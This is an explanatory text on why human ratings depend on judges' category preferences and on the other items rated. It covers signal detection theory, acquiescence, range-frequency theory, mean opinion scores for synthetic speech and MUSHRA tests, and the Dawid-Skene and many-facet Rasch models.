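The best rating sometimes depends on how bad each possible error is, not just on how close the rating is likely to be to the truth. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 10% chance that a comment is harmful, and that missing a harmful comment is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Approving the comment has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, and flagging it has an expected loss of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9, so the moderator should flag it. If the two errors were equally bad, the expected losses would be 0.1 for approving and 0.9 for flagging, and the same moderator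 with the same impression should approve the comment.

The best threshold also depends on how often harmful comments occur. An ambiguous phrase might appear in half of harmful comments and a tenth of harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 250 harmful ones, 125 harmful and 75 harmless comments would contain the phrase, so a comment that contains it is probably harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, 5 harmful and 99 harmless comments would contain it, so a comment that contains it is probably harmless. A judge who practised on the first batch and kept the same threshold for the second would flag far too many comments. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, can be used to calculate the exact threshold from these frequencies and how serious each kind of error is.

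Whether a low threshold for "harmful" counts as a bias depends on what the labels are for. A low threshold makes sense when the aim is to remove dangerous comments, but the same labels will overstate how common harm is. Judges may also have different incentives from the people who use the data. An annotator who loses pay for each missed harmful comment, but never for a false alarm, has good reason to flag a comment whenever in doubt. Similarly, respondents in the experiment by Eckman and colleagues had an incentive to answer "no", because a truthful "yes" took up more of their time.

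### Labels of unequal strength

Judges with no preference for any category may still use the categories unevenly because of what the labels mean. Krosnick and colleagues advise against the set "very good, good, poor", because "good" is much closer in meaning to "very good" than to "poor". Suppose people place "very good" at 9, "good" at 7.5 and "poor" at 2 on a quality scale from 0 to 10, and choose the nearest label. The thresholds will then be halfway between the labels, at 8.25 and 4.75. Judges will rate an item of quality 5 as "good", although nobody thinks it is particularly good, because the form has no label for mediocre.

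Translation can move the thresholds further. If the word for "good" in another language suggests a quality closer to 6, its speakers' thresholds will be 7.5 and 4. They will call an item of quality 8 "very good" where English speakers call it "good", and an item of quality 4.5 "good" where English speakers call it "poor". Anyone comparing the two sets of ratings might conclude that one nation is more lenient than the other.

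People who share a language also understand labels differently. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a study by Mosier in which students disagreed reliably about the meaning of "frequently", "indifferent" and "desirable". They also rated "good" above "better", so scale designers cannot rely on grammar to order labels.

Another problem with agreement scales is that the same response can have opposite meanings. Krosnick and Presser give the example of "I am usually pretty calm", which people may disagree with because they are never calm or because they are always very calm.

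### The dispute over lasting habits

All these causes lie partly in the task, and a researcher could change them from one day to the next. Many psychologists of the 1950s thought that something more permanent was also involved. *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI* (1960) made a strong claim of this kind about the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire. The inventory's scales differ in the proportion of their items that count towards the score when answered "true". The higher that proportion, the more closely a scale was tied to the main dimension on which people's results differed, with four correlations above .85. This suggested that the inventory largely measured a readiness to say "true".

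In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer criticised this line of work in "The great response-style myth", arguing that response styles mattered little compared with the content of the questions. Part of his case was that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlated with each other, although they should have if they were all measuring one habit.

Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, found evidence that supported Rorer. In the pool of items from which the inventory came, the type of content was far from independent of which answer counted towards the score. If, say, most items about worry count when answered "true", worried people will give many "true" answers even if they have no preference for that response. Dicken concluded that the earlier evidence for acquiescence was at least partly an artefact.

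Rorer's criticism applies less well to other questionnaires. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* accepts that acquiescence was not a major factor in the MMPI but maintains that it was one in scales of authoritarian attitudes. The items on those scales were ambiguous, and agreement was always scored in the same direction. Like Cronbach, the article links the effect to uncertainty, an idea that Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, traces to the beginning of research on acquiescence. Even a lasting habit of this kind would hardly show on clear questions.

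Another possible explanation for the weak correlations between measures is that more than one underlying disposition contributes to any single response style, as Damarin and Messick concluded in *Response Styles as Personality Variables*. For example, one person may agree with whatever a statement says, while another accepts any description of himself but rejects denials. Both will say "yes" to "I am cheerful", but only the first will also say "yes" to "I am not cheerful". A further difficulty for Rorer is that a simple count of agreements is a reliable measure when half the statements contradict the other half, even if the statements are fairly clear.

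### How long do the preferences last?

Krosnick and Presser give the consistency of acquiescence as about .75 over one month, .67 over four months and .35 over four years. A value of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Random error lowers all three figures, so comparing them is more useful than looking at any one alone. The four-year figure is a little under half the one-month figure, which suggests that about half of the consistency seen after a month remains after four years. This is a rough estimate, because the figures may come from different groups and questionnaires.

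These figures are not a full answer to Rorer. The studies Krosnick and Presser cite as examples date from 1943 to 1960, before he wrote. If a questionnaire does not balance its statements, people who agreed with it once will agree again if their opinions stay the same, whether or not they have a habit of agreeing. Consistency across unrelated subjects is better evidence of a habit. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) cites later research in which the personal part of people's category preferences was stable across different subjects and over several years.

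Other preferences vary in how well they carry over. The naval cadets' use of "?" carried over well between similar inventories, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite a figure of .85 for a tendency to choose intermediate categories on tests of how cautiously students draw conclusions. Extreme responding carried over less well in Rundquist's study of 111 factory workers, correlating at only .40 between questions on interests and on personality. Rundquist took this as a sign that the situation was responsible. Rosenberg and colleagues thought he might have weakened the correlation by adding the two ends of the scale together, since a person may favour only one of them.

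Kutscher and Eid tried to reduce the part of category bias that comes from the rating format. They asked 7,042 online workers to rate eight statements about their well-being twice, once on an assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points and once on whichever of these scales they preferred. When people chose their own scale, 55–58% used the categories in the ordinary way, with each category being the most likely answer at some level of well-being, an increase of 12–15% over the assigned scales. More than two in five people still showed some other pattern on the scale they had chosen, so personal habit could still play a considerable part.

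A habit can last without being inherited. *Acquiescence Bias*, a chapter in an online book, describes a 2013 study by Kam and colleagues that compared identical and non-identical twins and found no link between acquiescence and shared genes. The chapter also says that acquiescence varies with culture. National differences are hard to interpret, however. Kutscher and Eid compare two earlier studies of job satisfaction that used the same statistical method. Both found people who favoured the extreme categories. The study of Australian employees also found a group who favoured the two categories nearest each end, while the study of American online workers found a group who avoided the extremes. Nationality is only one possible explanation, because the Americans may have had far more practice with questionnaires.

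Evidence that people keep their habits is compatible with evidence that the task matters. The correlations over time compare people with one another, so they would stay the same if a change of format made everyone agree more by the same amount. The task can greatly change which categories are popular overall. For example, people chose honesty less often, by 17 percentage points, when a list was reversed. Differences between people doing the same task seem mostly to last for a month and then fade over the years. A judge's ratings from last month should therefore be a good guide to how that judge will use the same scale on similar items now, but a much weaker guide to how the judge will rate in a different task, or in the same one four years later.

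## Why does a rating depend on the other items being rated?

A judge with steady habits may still rate the same item differently when the items around it change. A middling essay usually gets a better mark among nine weak essays than among nine excellent ones. In both cases, its mark moves away from those of the other essays. An uncertain judge's tendency to mark items closer to the usual quality cannot explain this, because it would move the essay's mark towards the others.

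The best-known explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. According to this theory, judges try both to divide the range between the worst and best items into equal parts, one for each category, and to use each category equally often. When these aims conflict, the rating is a compromise between them.

### Range and rank

The theory expresses the compromise as a weighted mean:

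J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's place in the range, and F is its rank in the set:

R = (item's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

F = (rank from the bottom − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The range and rank values both run from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. The weight w shows how much the judge relies on the range, and w = 0.5 gives range and rank equal influence. On a five-point scale, the rating is 1 + 4J, which need not be a whole number because it represents an average over many judges.

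Suppose one group of judges rates items with values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and another group rates items with values 1, 4, 7, 8 and 10. Both sets include the item of value 4 and have the same worst and best items, so R for that item is 3/9, or 0.33, in both. The item is second from the top in the first set, which makes F 0.75, and second from the bottom in the second set, which makes F 0.25. With w = 0.5, J is 0.54 in the first set and 0.29 in the second, so the item's rating is about 3.2 in the first and 2.2 in the second. The rating is a full point lower in the second set, although the item and the ends of the range are the same.

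A judge who went only by range (w = 1) would give the item 2.3 in both sets, but changing the ends of the range would affect this judge too. If the item of value 10 were removed from the first set, the item of value 4 would be the best one left, and its rating would rise to 5 whatever the value of w. This is range-equalising bias, the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale, however narrow the real range of the items. Listening-test researchers use a separate name, stimulus spacing bias, for shifts that occur when the ends stay the same and the items between them change.

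Judges have sensible reasons to rate this way. Words like "good" and "large" usually imply a comparison, so a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Spreading the ratings out also makes them more informative, because a judge who gave all five items a 4 would not show which was best. Rating this way causes problems when someone treats the ratings as absolute measurements.

The formula may not describe how judges reach their ratings. Masin and Busetto tested Parducci's model and three rivals in experiments where two anchors marked the ends of the scale. All four models failed to predict one of the effects they observed, although an extension of one rival could predict it. The formula is still a useful summary of which way ratings move and roughly how far.

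### Fewer categories, larger shifts

Parducci and Wedell (1986), in *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*, asked people to rate the sizes of squares in sets where either small or large squares were more common. The same square got a higher rating when most of the others were small. This shift was larger when the scale had fewer categories or the squares came in more sizes, a pattern known as the category effect.

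The effect makes sense if judges also want to give identical squares the same rating. Suppose a judge sees 20 squares in five sizes. In one session the smallest size appears ten times and the others appear four, three, two and one times, in order of size. Another session reverses these frequencies. If the only categories are "small" and "large", the judge can use both equally often by calling only the smallest size "small" in the first session and only the largest size "large" in the second. The judge's rating of the middle size then changes from "large" to "small".

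With 100 categories, spreading the ratings evenly would mean giving ten identical squares ten different ratings. A consistent judge will not do that, so the frequencies have less influence. But if the ten squares differed slightly in size, the judge could give them different ratings without being inconsistent, and the shift would grow again.

If this explanation is right, a long scale protects much less against the influence of context when the items are all different. Essays, speech samples and chatbot answers usually differ from one another, so replacing a five-point scale with a 100-point one may do little to reduce that influence.

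### Comparing only the best voices

Developers of synthetic speech have long relied on the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings, usually on a five-point scale. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured how much this score depends on the other voices in the test. They started with an existing test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems. The 187 covered more than a decade of speech synthesis and voice conversion, and included some recordings of real people.

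Cooper and Yamagishi then re-tested the top 50%, 25%, 12% and 6% of these systems, using samples from the original test. They recruited 200 native speakers of English and let each listener take part only once, so that nobody carried impressions from one test to another. The smallest test had 11 systems, five of which were natural speech.

| Test | Systems | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with the original, top 11 | Largest fall in score |
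|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| Top 50% | 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | .83 | 1.05 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | .68 | 1.11 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | .63 | 0.89 |
| Top 6% | 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | .31 | 1.28 |

None of the top 11 systems received a rating of 1 in the original test, but listeners gave many 1s when they heard only those 11. The system that came last, an entry in a 2011 speech synthesis competition, lost 1.28 points. Ratings changed much less for systems at the top of their tests, and no system gained more than 0.15 points.

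Chance in the original test could explain only a little of this fall. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the chance error in an average of 304 ratings would be about 0.06. Differences between the old and new listeners could explain more. But the same system had already lost 0.89 points in the top-12% test, which also used native English speakers and collected the same number of ratings per system. The further loss of 0.39 in the top-6% test is hard to explain except by the narrower range, although only 24 people took that test.

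However, listeners did not treat the scale as purely relative. If they had, the worst system in each test would have averaged close to 1, and better systems would have fallen further when they became the worst. Instead, the largest fall was around one point in every test, and listeners chose high ratings more often than low ones even when they heard only the top 11 systems. They had presumably heard worse synthetic voices elsewhere and still remembered them. The formula can allow for this if the range includes remembered items. In a set with values 7, 8 and 10, the item of value 7 has R = 0 if the range starts at 7, but R = 0.67 if the judge remembers an item of value 1.

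Narrowing the range also made it easier to tell good systems apart. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 systems, only two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest. More data cannot fully explain this, because there were 11 differences in the top-50% test, which had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original. Part of the increase may come from the significance threshold, which Cooper and Yamagishi made stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. If they set it separately for each test, it was far stricter in the original, with 17,391 possible pairs, than in the smallest, with 55.

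The order of the top 11 systems also changed, which range-frequency theory does not predict. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that systems swapped places only if the original test had found no significant difference between them, so the original order may have been unreliable. But noise in the original ranking should have weakened its agreement with all four new tests, and that ranking agreed well with the one from the top-50% test. Another possible explanation is that listeners who hear only good voices pay attention to different flaws. With only 11 systems, the correlations are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

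Adding better items can hide differences between items lower on the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study that retested three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The older systems kept their order but scored a full point lower, and the difference between two of them was no longer significant.

### Do fixed reference samples help?

If judges stretch the scale to fit the items they receive, an obvious remedy is to give them all the same examples of good and bad quality. The standard listening test, MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), does this. Listeners compare several versions of a recording and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include the original, which is unlabelled and serves as the hidden reference, and deliberately degraded copies called anchors.

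Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, tested how well these samples keep the rating scale fixed. He made two sets of 11 versions of a jazz-rock recording by removing different amounts of the high frequencies. Both sets included the same reference, low-quality anchor, mid-quality anchor and three other versions. The remaining five were all better than the mid-quality anchor in one set and all worse in the other. He assigned 120 untrained listeners to the two sets and kept the results of the 99 who passed checks such as identifying the original.

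The mid-quality anchor scored 27 points higher among the mostly poor versions than among the mostly good ones. Range-frequency theory predicts a gap of nearly this size. The anchor ranked eighth from the bottom in the mostly poor set and third from the bottom in the mostly good set, so F was 0.7 and 0.2, while R was the same in both. With w = 0.5, the difference in J is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 points on a 100-point scale. The theory also suggests that the reference and the low-quality anchor could not prevent the shift because they fix only the ends of the range, and an item's rank still depends on all the items in between.

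Zieliński had suspected that the usual row of sliders encouraged listeners to space their ratings evenly. Showing one slider at a time did not reduce the shift. Training may help a little, since two earlier experiments with experienced listeners found maximum shifts of 22 and 17 points, but the experiments could have differed in other ways. Labels such as "good" and "poor" don't seem to be the main cause either. In *Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*, Balyka and Zielinski (2025) had more than 120 untrained listeners rate sets of mostly good or mostly bad recordings, on scales with and without labels. The spacing of the recordings distorted the ratings more than the labels did.

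Fixed samples can also make results differ between tests if researchers choose different ones. Schinkel-Bielefeld and Leschanowsky (2015), in *How Much Is the Use of a Rating Scale by a Listener*, found that listeners moved their scale by up to 60% of the change in an anchor's quality. An anchor that is 5 points better could therefore move the other scores by up to 3 points, which is enough to matter when systems have similar scores.

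Testing rival systems separately is one way to stop them from influencing each other's scores. In *MUSHRA-1S*, Lechler and Balić (2025) had listeners rate speech codecs, which compress recordings of speech, one at a time beside a fixed reference and anchor. In their first two experiments, the results came within 3.4 points of those from a standard MUSHRA test. But Lechler and Balić had rescaled the scores to make the reference and anchor match, and they treated the standard test as the truth. Scores in the standard test are sensitive to context, so agreement with them is poor evidence that the new method avoids this problem.

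In Lechler and Balić's third experiment, the choice of anchor still mattered. A better anchor lowered the codecs' scores and reversed the order of two of them. Stablecodec scored below ESC with the poorer anchor, both in the first test and when they repeated it, but above ESC with the better one. They suspected that the poorer anchor's particular flaws were responsible but could not fully explain the result.

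Judges may also disagree about where a reference sample belongs on the scale. Torcoli, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ODAQ*, ran the same MUSHRA test with identical samples in Germany and the United States. The American laboratory's average scores for the anchors were about 6 to 12 points higher, possibly because the two groups understood the labels differently.

Even the word "anchor" can affect ratings. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of eight students with the same sounds but used the word with only one group. That group later rated the anchors over 10 points lower when they appeared among other kinds of distortion than when they were two more steps in a series of similar sounds. The other group rated them about the same in both cases. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people who know which samples are the anchors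 may automatically rate them lowest.

Researchers can also control the mixture of items that each judge sees. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) presented synthetic speech in batches of five that covered a wide range of quality, and listeners could compare the samples before rating them. Every batch should then have a similar range, and samples of similar quality should receive similar ranks, but the scores still depend on which systems the researchers included.

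In the most extreme design, each person rates only one item. Zieliński notes that this can reduce some of the effects of spacing, but it needs far more people and may miss small differences. It also cannot remove all context, because judges still compare the item with whatever they remember.

### Scores from different sessions

If the context moves the scale, it is unsafe to compare scores from different sessions directly. For the two sets of five items above, range-frequency theory predicts these ratings:

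| Value of item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in first set | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 | – | – | 5.0 |
| Rating in second set | 1.0 | – | – | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

The item of value 3 scores 2.4 in the first set, while the item of value 4 scores 2.2 in the second. Someone who had only the scores would choose the worse item, even though each group ranked its own items correctly. More judges would not help, because they would only make the two misleading averages more precise.

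Including the same items in both sessions can reveal a shift, but this depends on where those items fall on the scale. In Zieliński's experiment, the gap between the two sets of scores was largest in the middle of the scale and shrank towards the ends. A researcher who compared only the best and worst recordings could have concluded that the sessions matched and missed a gap of 27 points in the middle. Subtracting a constant from one set of scores would not have removed the gap, because its size varied along the scale.

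In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) advise reviewers that mean opinion scores from different papers or separate listening tests cannot be meaningfully compared. Authors who want to claim that their system beats another should include both in the same test.

The published scores of Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, show how comparing ratings from different tests can mislead. Cooper and Yamagishi list scores of 4.53 from 2018, 4.20 from 2020 and 3.01 from 2022. The tests differed in their listeners, sentences and training data, among other things, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from better competitors. A new system that scored 4.0 in the 2022 test would have beaten Tacotron 2 by almost a full point, but it would seem worse to a reader who compared it with the 2018 score.

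The same problem affects claims about a single system. Zielinski (2016) warns researchers not to turn a score back into the label at that point on the scale, in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)*. An average of 4 does not show that listeners would call a system "good" in another test, and a developer could raise the average by testing the system beside worse ones.

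## How can a category preference be told apart from a real judgement?

A moderator labels 62 of every 100 comments "harmful". The batch may contain many harmful comments, or the moderator may have a low threshold for calling a comment harmful. The percentage fits both explanations, because it depends on the comments and the judge together:

share labelled harmful = (share truly harmful × hit rate) + (share truly harmless × false-alarm rate)

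A judge's hit rate is the share of harmful comments they label harmful, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless comments they label harmful. A moderator with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% would label about 62% of all comments harmful if 68% of them were harmful. Another moderator, with rates of 93.3% and 30.9%, would label the same share harmful if half of the comments were harmful.

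Researchers separate a category preference from a real judgement by fitting a statistical model that describes the items and the judge together. Which model they use depends on whether the task has two categories, several unordered categories, or an ordered scale.

### Two categories: signal detection theory

Signal detection theory treats a yes-or-no label as a comparison between a judge's impression and a threshold, which researchers call the criterion. A judge labels a comment "harmful" whenever the impression of how harmful it is lies above the criterion. In this model, impressions of harmless comments follow a bell curve, and impressions of harmful comments follow another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The curves overlap, so no criterion separates the comments perfectly.

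Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge can tell harmful comments from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the judge says "harmful" readily.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

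Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose two new judges, A and B, label comments whose correct labels the researcher knows. Judge A has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while judge B has a hit rate of 93.3% and a false-alarm rate of 30.9%.

Judge A: d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½ × (1 − 1) = 0

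Judge B: d′ = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −½ × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5

B can tell the comments apart as well as A, but draws the line half a standard deviation lower. B's false-alarm rate alone would not have revealed this, because a judge with 69.1% hits and 30.9% false alarms has the same false-alarm rate but a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. That judge has no leaning towards "harmful" but finds the comments harder to tell apart than B does.

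Accuracy is misleading too. If half the comments are harmful, A labels 84% of them correctly and B 81%. If a tenth are harmful, A still gets 84% right but B gets only 72%. Someone comparing these scores might conclude that B is less perceptive, although the whole gap comes from the criterion.

As with the earlier moderator who had good reason to flag doubtful comments, the criterion with the lowest expected loss depends on how common harmful comments are and what each error costs:

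best c = ln[(share harmless / share harmful) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If a tenth of the comments are harmful and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion for a judge with a d′ of 2 is ln(9/20)/2, or about −0.4, so B's criterion is better than A's in this case.

These estimates need a fair number of known answers. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless comments, each judge's c would have a margin of error of about ±0.3, barely precise enough to tell A and B apart. The formulas also assume that the two curves have the same width. If impressions of harmful comments vary more than impressions of harmless ones, part of that difference will look like a shift in the criterion. Researchers cannot detect this from a single pair of rates, but they can check for it by asking judges how sure they are, which gives several thresholds for each judge.

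### Unordered labels: the confusion matrix

The judge who filed a fifth of the billing messages and a fifth of the technical ones under "other" might have this confusion matrix:

| True category | Judge says "billing" | Judge says "technical" | Judge says "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Technical | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 98% |

If 40% of messages are about billing, 40% are technical and 20% are something else, the judge will label 35.6% of them "other" (8% + 8% + 19.6%). Only 55% of the messages labelled "other" belong there, but the judge's "billing" labels are right more than 99% of the time. Anyone who knew the matrix could therefore trust this judge's "billing" labels much more than the "other" labels.

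Filling in the matrix requires the true categories, which most labelling projects don't have. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true categories and the judges' matrices together. It needs several judges per item, and a simple version goes like this:

1. Give each item the label that most of its judges chose.
2. Treat those labels as the truth. Count how often each judge reports each category for each supposedly true one, and how common each category is.
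3. Use these figures to recalculate each item's category. For every possible category, multiply its frequency by the chance that each judge would give the label they actually gave if that category were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each item as a mixture of categories in proportion to these probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

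Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose two judges with the matrix above call a message "other", and a third, more careful judge calls it "billing". The careful judge is right 90% of the time and divides the errors equally between the two wrong categories.

Billing: 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0144

Technical: 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0008

Other: 0.2 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0096

After rescaling, the message has a 58% chance of being about billing and a 39% chance of being "other". Two votes for "other" are weak evidence when both come from people who overuse that category.

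The repetition matters because the first guess contains the judges' own errors. Suppose two judges similar to A and one similar to B label 1,000 comments, half of them harmful, and their labels match their hit and false-alarm rates exactly.

| Estimate | From the majority vote | After one repetition | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful comments | 53.3% | 52.7% | 50% |
| A's hit rate | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84% |
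| A's false-alarm rate | 10.9% | 13.5% | 16% |
| B's hit rate | 93.9% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| B's false-alarm rate | 25.9% | 28.3% | 30.9% |

The majority vote makes every judge look more accurate than they are. When B wrongly flags a comment and another judge does too, the majority label becomes "harmful" and B's false alarm is counted as a hit. Repeating the steps gradually corrects this error, and the method recovers the true figures without anyone supplying a correct label.

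The method is harder to apply to real data. A matrix for three categories contains six independent numbers, and one for ten categories contains 90, far too many to estimate for someone who has labelled a few dozen items. The method also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the true category is fixed. If a strangely worded billing message misleads all three judges, the method will treat their agreement as strong evidence for the wrong label.

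### Ordered scales: the many-facet Rasch model

A confusion matrix ignores order, so mistaking a 4 for a 5 is no more closely related to its layout than mistaking a 1 for a 5. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre developed in the late 1980s, uses the order and needs far fewer numbers:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − question difficulty − severity − threshold k

P(k) is the probability that the judge chooses category k, and P(k−1) is the probability that they choose the category below. Difficulty is a property of the question, which psychologists usually call an "item". For example, a comment is less likely to get a high rating on a question about genocide than on one about insults. Severity is a property of the judge, and each extra unit of it multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories by about 0.37.

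Suppose a judge of severity 0 rates a middling answer, of quality 0, to a question of difficulty 0 on a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The log odds of each category against the one below it are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The probabilities of the five categories are therefore in the ratio 1 : 4.5 : 7.4 : 4.5 : 1, or about 5%, 24%, 40%, 24% and 5%.

Now move the lower two thresholds down by 1 and the upper two up by 1, to −2.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The ratio becomes 1 : 12.2 : 54.6 : 12.2 : 1, and the judge gives the middling answer a 3 in 67% of cases instead of 40%. This is central tendency. Its effect is easier to see with a poor answer (quality −2) and a good one (quality 2) added:

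| Judge | Average rating: poor | Average rating: middling | Average rating: good | Share of 1s and 5s for the middling answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Severe (severity of 1) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Central (thresholds spread out by 1) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2% |
| Inconsistent (half the usual discrimination) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 22% |

A model with one severity figure per judge would treat the central judge as typical, because the errors on good and poor answers cancel.

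Averages cannot identify central tendency either, because the inconsistent judge's averages are also pulled towards 3. This judge has low discrimination, the number that multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula, so the ratings depend less on quality. The full spread of ratings can distinguish the two judges, because the inconsistent judge gives the middling answer a 1 or a 5 about nine times as often as the central judge does. The standard model assumes that all judges discriminate equally well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* drops this assumption and gives each judge separate thresholds. It also allows for a judge who is harder on one particular person, or whose rating depends on whoever came just before.

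More flexible models need more data, but one extra parameter is sometimes enough. *Response Styles in Rating Scales* (Tutz and Berger, 2016) adds one that spreads the thresholds out or draws them together around the middle of the scale, as in the table above. In its example with three categories, someone who is equally likely to choose either end chooses the middle 45% of the time when the parameter is 0. This rises to 86% when the parameter is 2 and falls to 10% when it is −2. The parameter doesn't change the odds of choosing the top category over the bottom one, so those odds still reflect what the person thinks.

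Tutz and Berger applied the model to 3,816 Italians who had rated their happiness from 1 to 10. In an ordinary model, married people scored 0.048 higher than single people on the model's scale (standard error 0.022), a statistically significant difference. When the model allowed for response style, the gap fell to 0.026 (standard error 0.024), which could easily be chance. Married people had used the ends of the rating scale more than single people, and this apparently accounted for some of the gap in the ordinary model.

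This conclusion depends on a debatable assumption, because each person answered only one question. If married people really are more often very happy or very unhappy, their answers would look the same as a preference for extreme categories. Asking each person several questions on unrelated subjects would help tell the two apart, since a person's happiness should not make them choose the ends of a scale about bus services, for example.

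A judge may also favour a category between the middle and the ends of the scale. In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, Zhang, Heffernan and Lan gave each teacher a figure for consistency and a separate offset for every score from 0 to 4, so the offsets can represent a preference for any score. Their data had 141,612 answers from an online learning platform, but more than one teacher had scored only 523 of them. Agreement on those was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.083, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One question asked whether a girl named Jessie was correct that $9 is 0.75 of $12. One teacher gave "Jessie is wrong" no marks, and another gave "Jessie is incorrect" full marks.

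With so few shared answers, the model had to compare teachers on similarly worded answers, which it identified with a language model. This comparison is less direct, because if the language model misses a difference between two answers, that difference can look like one between teachers. Offsets that varied with the question and answer also predicted scores slightly better than fixed ones, so teachers' preferences evidently depended partly on what they were marking.

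### Separating direction from strength

Response-tree models replace the single choice from a row of categories with a series of smaller decisions. On a five-point agreement scale, a person might first decide whether to take a side, then whether to agree or disagree, and finally whether to do so strongly. Each rating is a path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the decisions along the path:

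P("strongly agree") = P(takes a side) × P(agrees) × P(answers strongly)

Suppose two people each take a side 80% of the time and each agree with the statement in 70% of those cases. One answers strongly 30% of the time and the other 80%.

| Person | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree | Strongly agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers strongly 30% of the time | 7% | 17% | 20% | 39% | 17% | 3.4 |
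| Answers strongly 80% of the time | 19% | 5% | 20% | 11% | 45% | 3.6 |

Both agree 56% of the time overall, but their averages differ. Recording only the direction of each answer would hide this difference.

This approach can lose part of the judgement if it treats every strong answer as style, because an excellent essay deserves "strongly agree" more than a fairly good one does. Researchers can model the last decision as depending on both quality and style, but they then need enough varied items per judge to estimate the two influences separately.

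Tree models also require the researcher to decide in advance which habits to look for. Kutscher and Eid point out that these models don't remove the effect of any response style the researcher left out. They instead used a mixture model, which sorts people into groups with different patterns of thresholds that the researcher interprets afterwards. However, mixture models need large samples. Kutscher and Eid also cite several studies in which some methods corrected the same data more successfully than others.

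### When scale points do not work in order

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is an example of using a many-facet model to study a large group of human judges. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers answered ten questions about the comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Nearly all the questions had five possible answers, often ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

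Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, found that workers did not distinguish consistently between all these answers. They merged neighbouring ones to make the scale work better. Sachdeva and Boudol, who later used the human scale as a reference for automated judges, list what remained:

| Scale points kept | Questions |
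|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment, respect |
| 4 | Insult, attacking or defending |
| 3 | Humiliation |
| 2 | Inferior or superior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, hate speech |

On a working scale, each threshold in the Rasch formula is higher than the one before, so every category is the most likely answer somewhere along the scale. Suppose a question has three categories and thresholds at −1 and 1. A comment halfway between them has a 58% chance of getting the middle rating. If the thresholds are the wrong way round, at 1 and −1, the same comment has only a 16% chance, and the middle rating is never the most likely one, whatever the comment's quality. A middle rating then reveals little about where the comment belongs.

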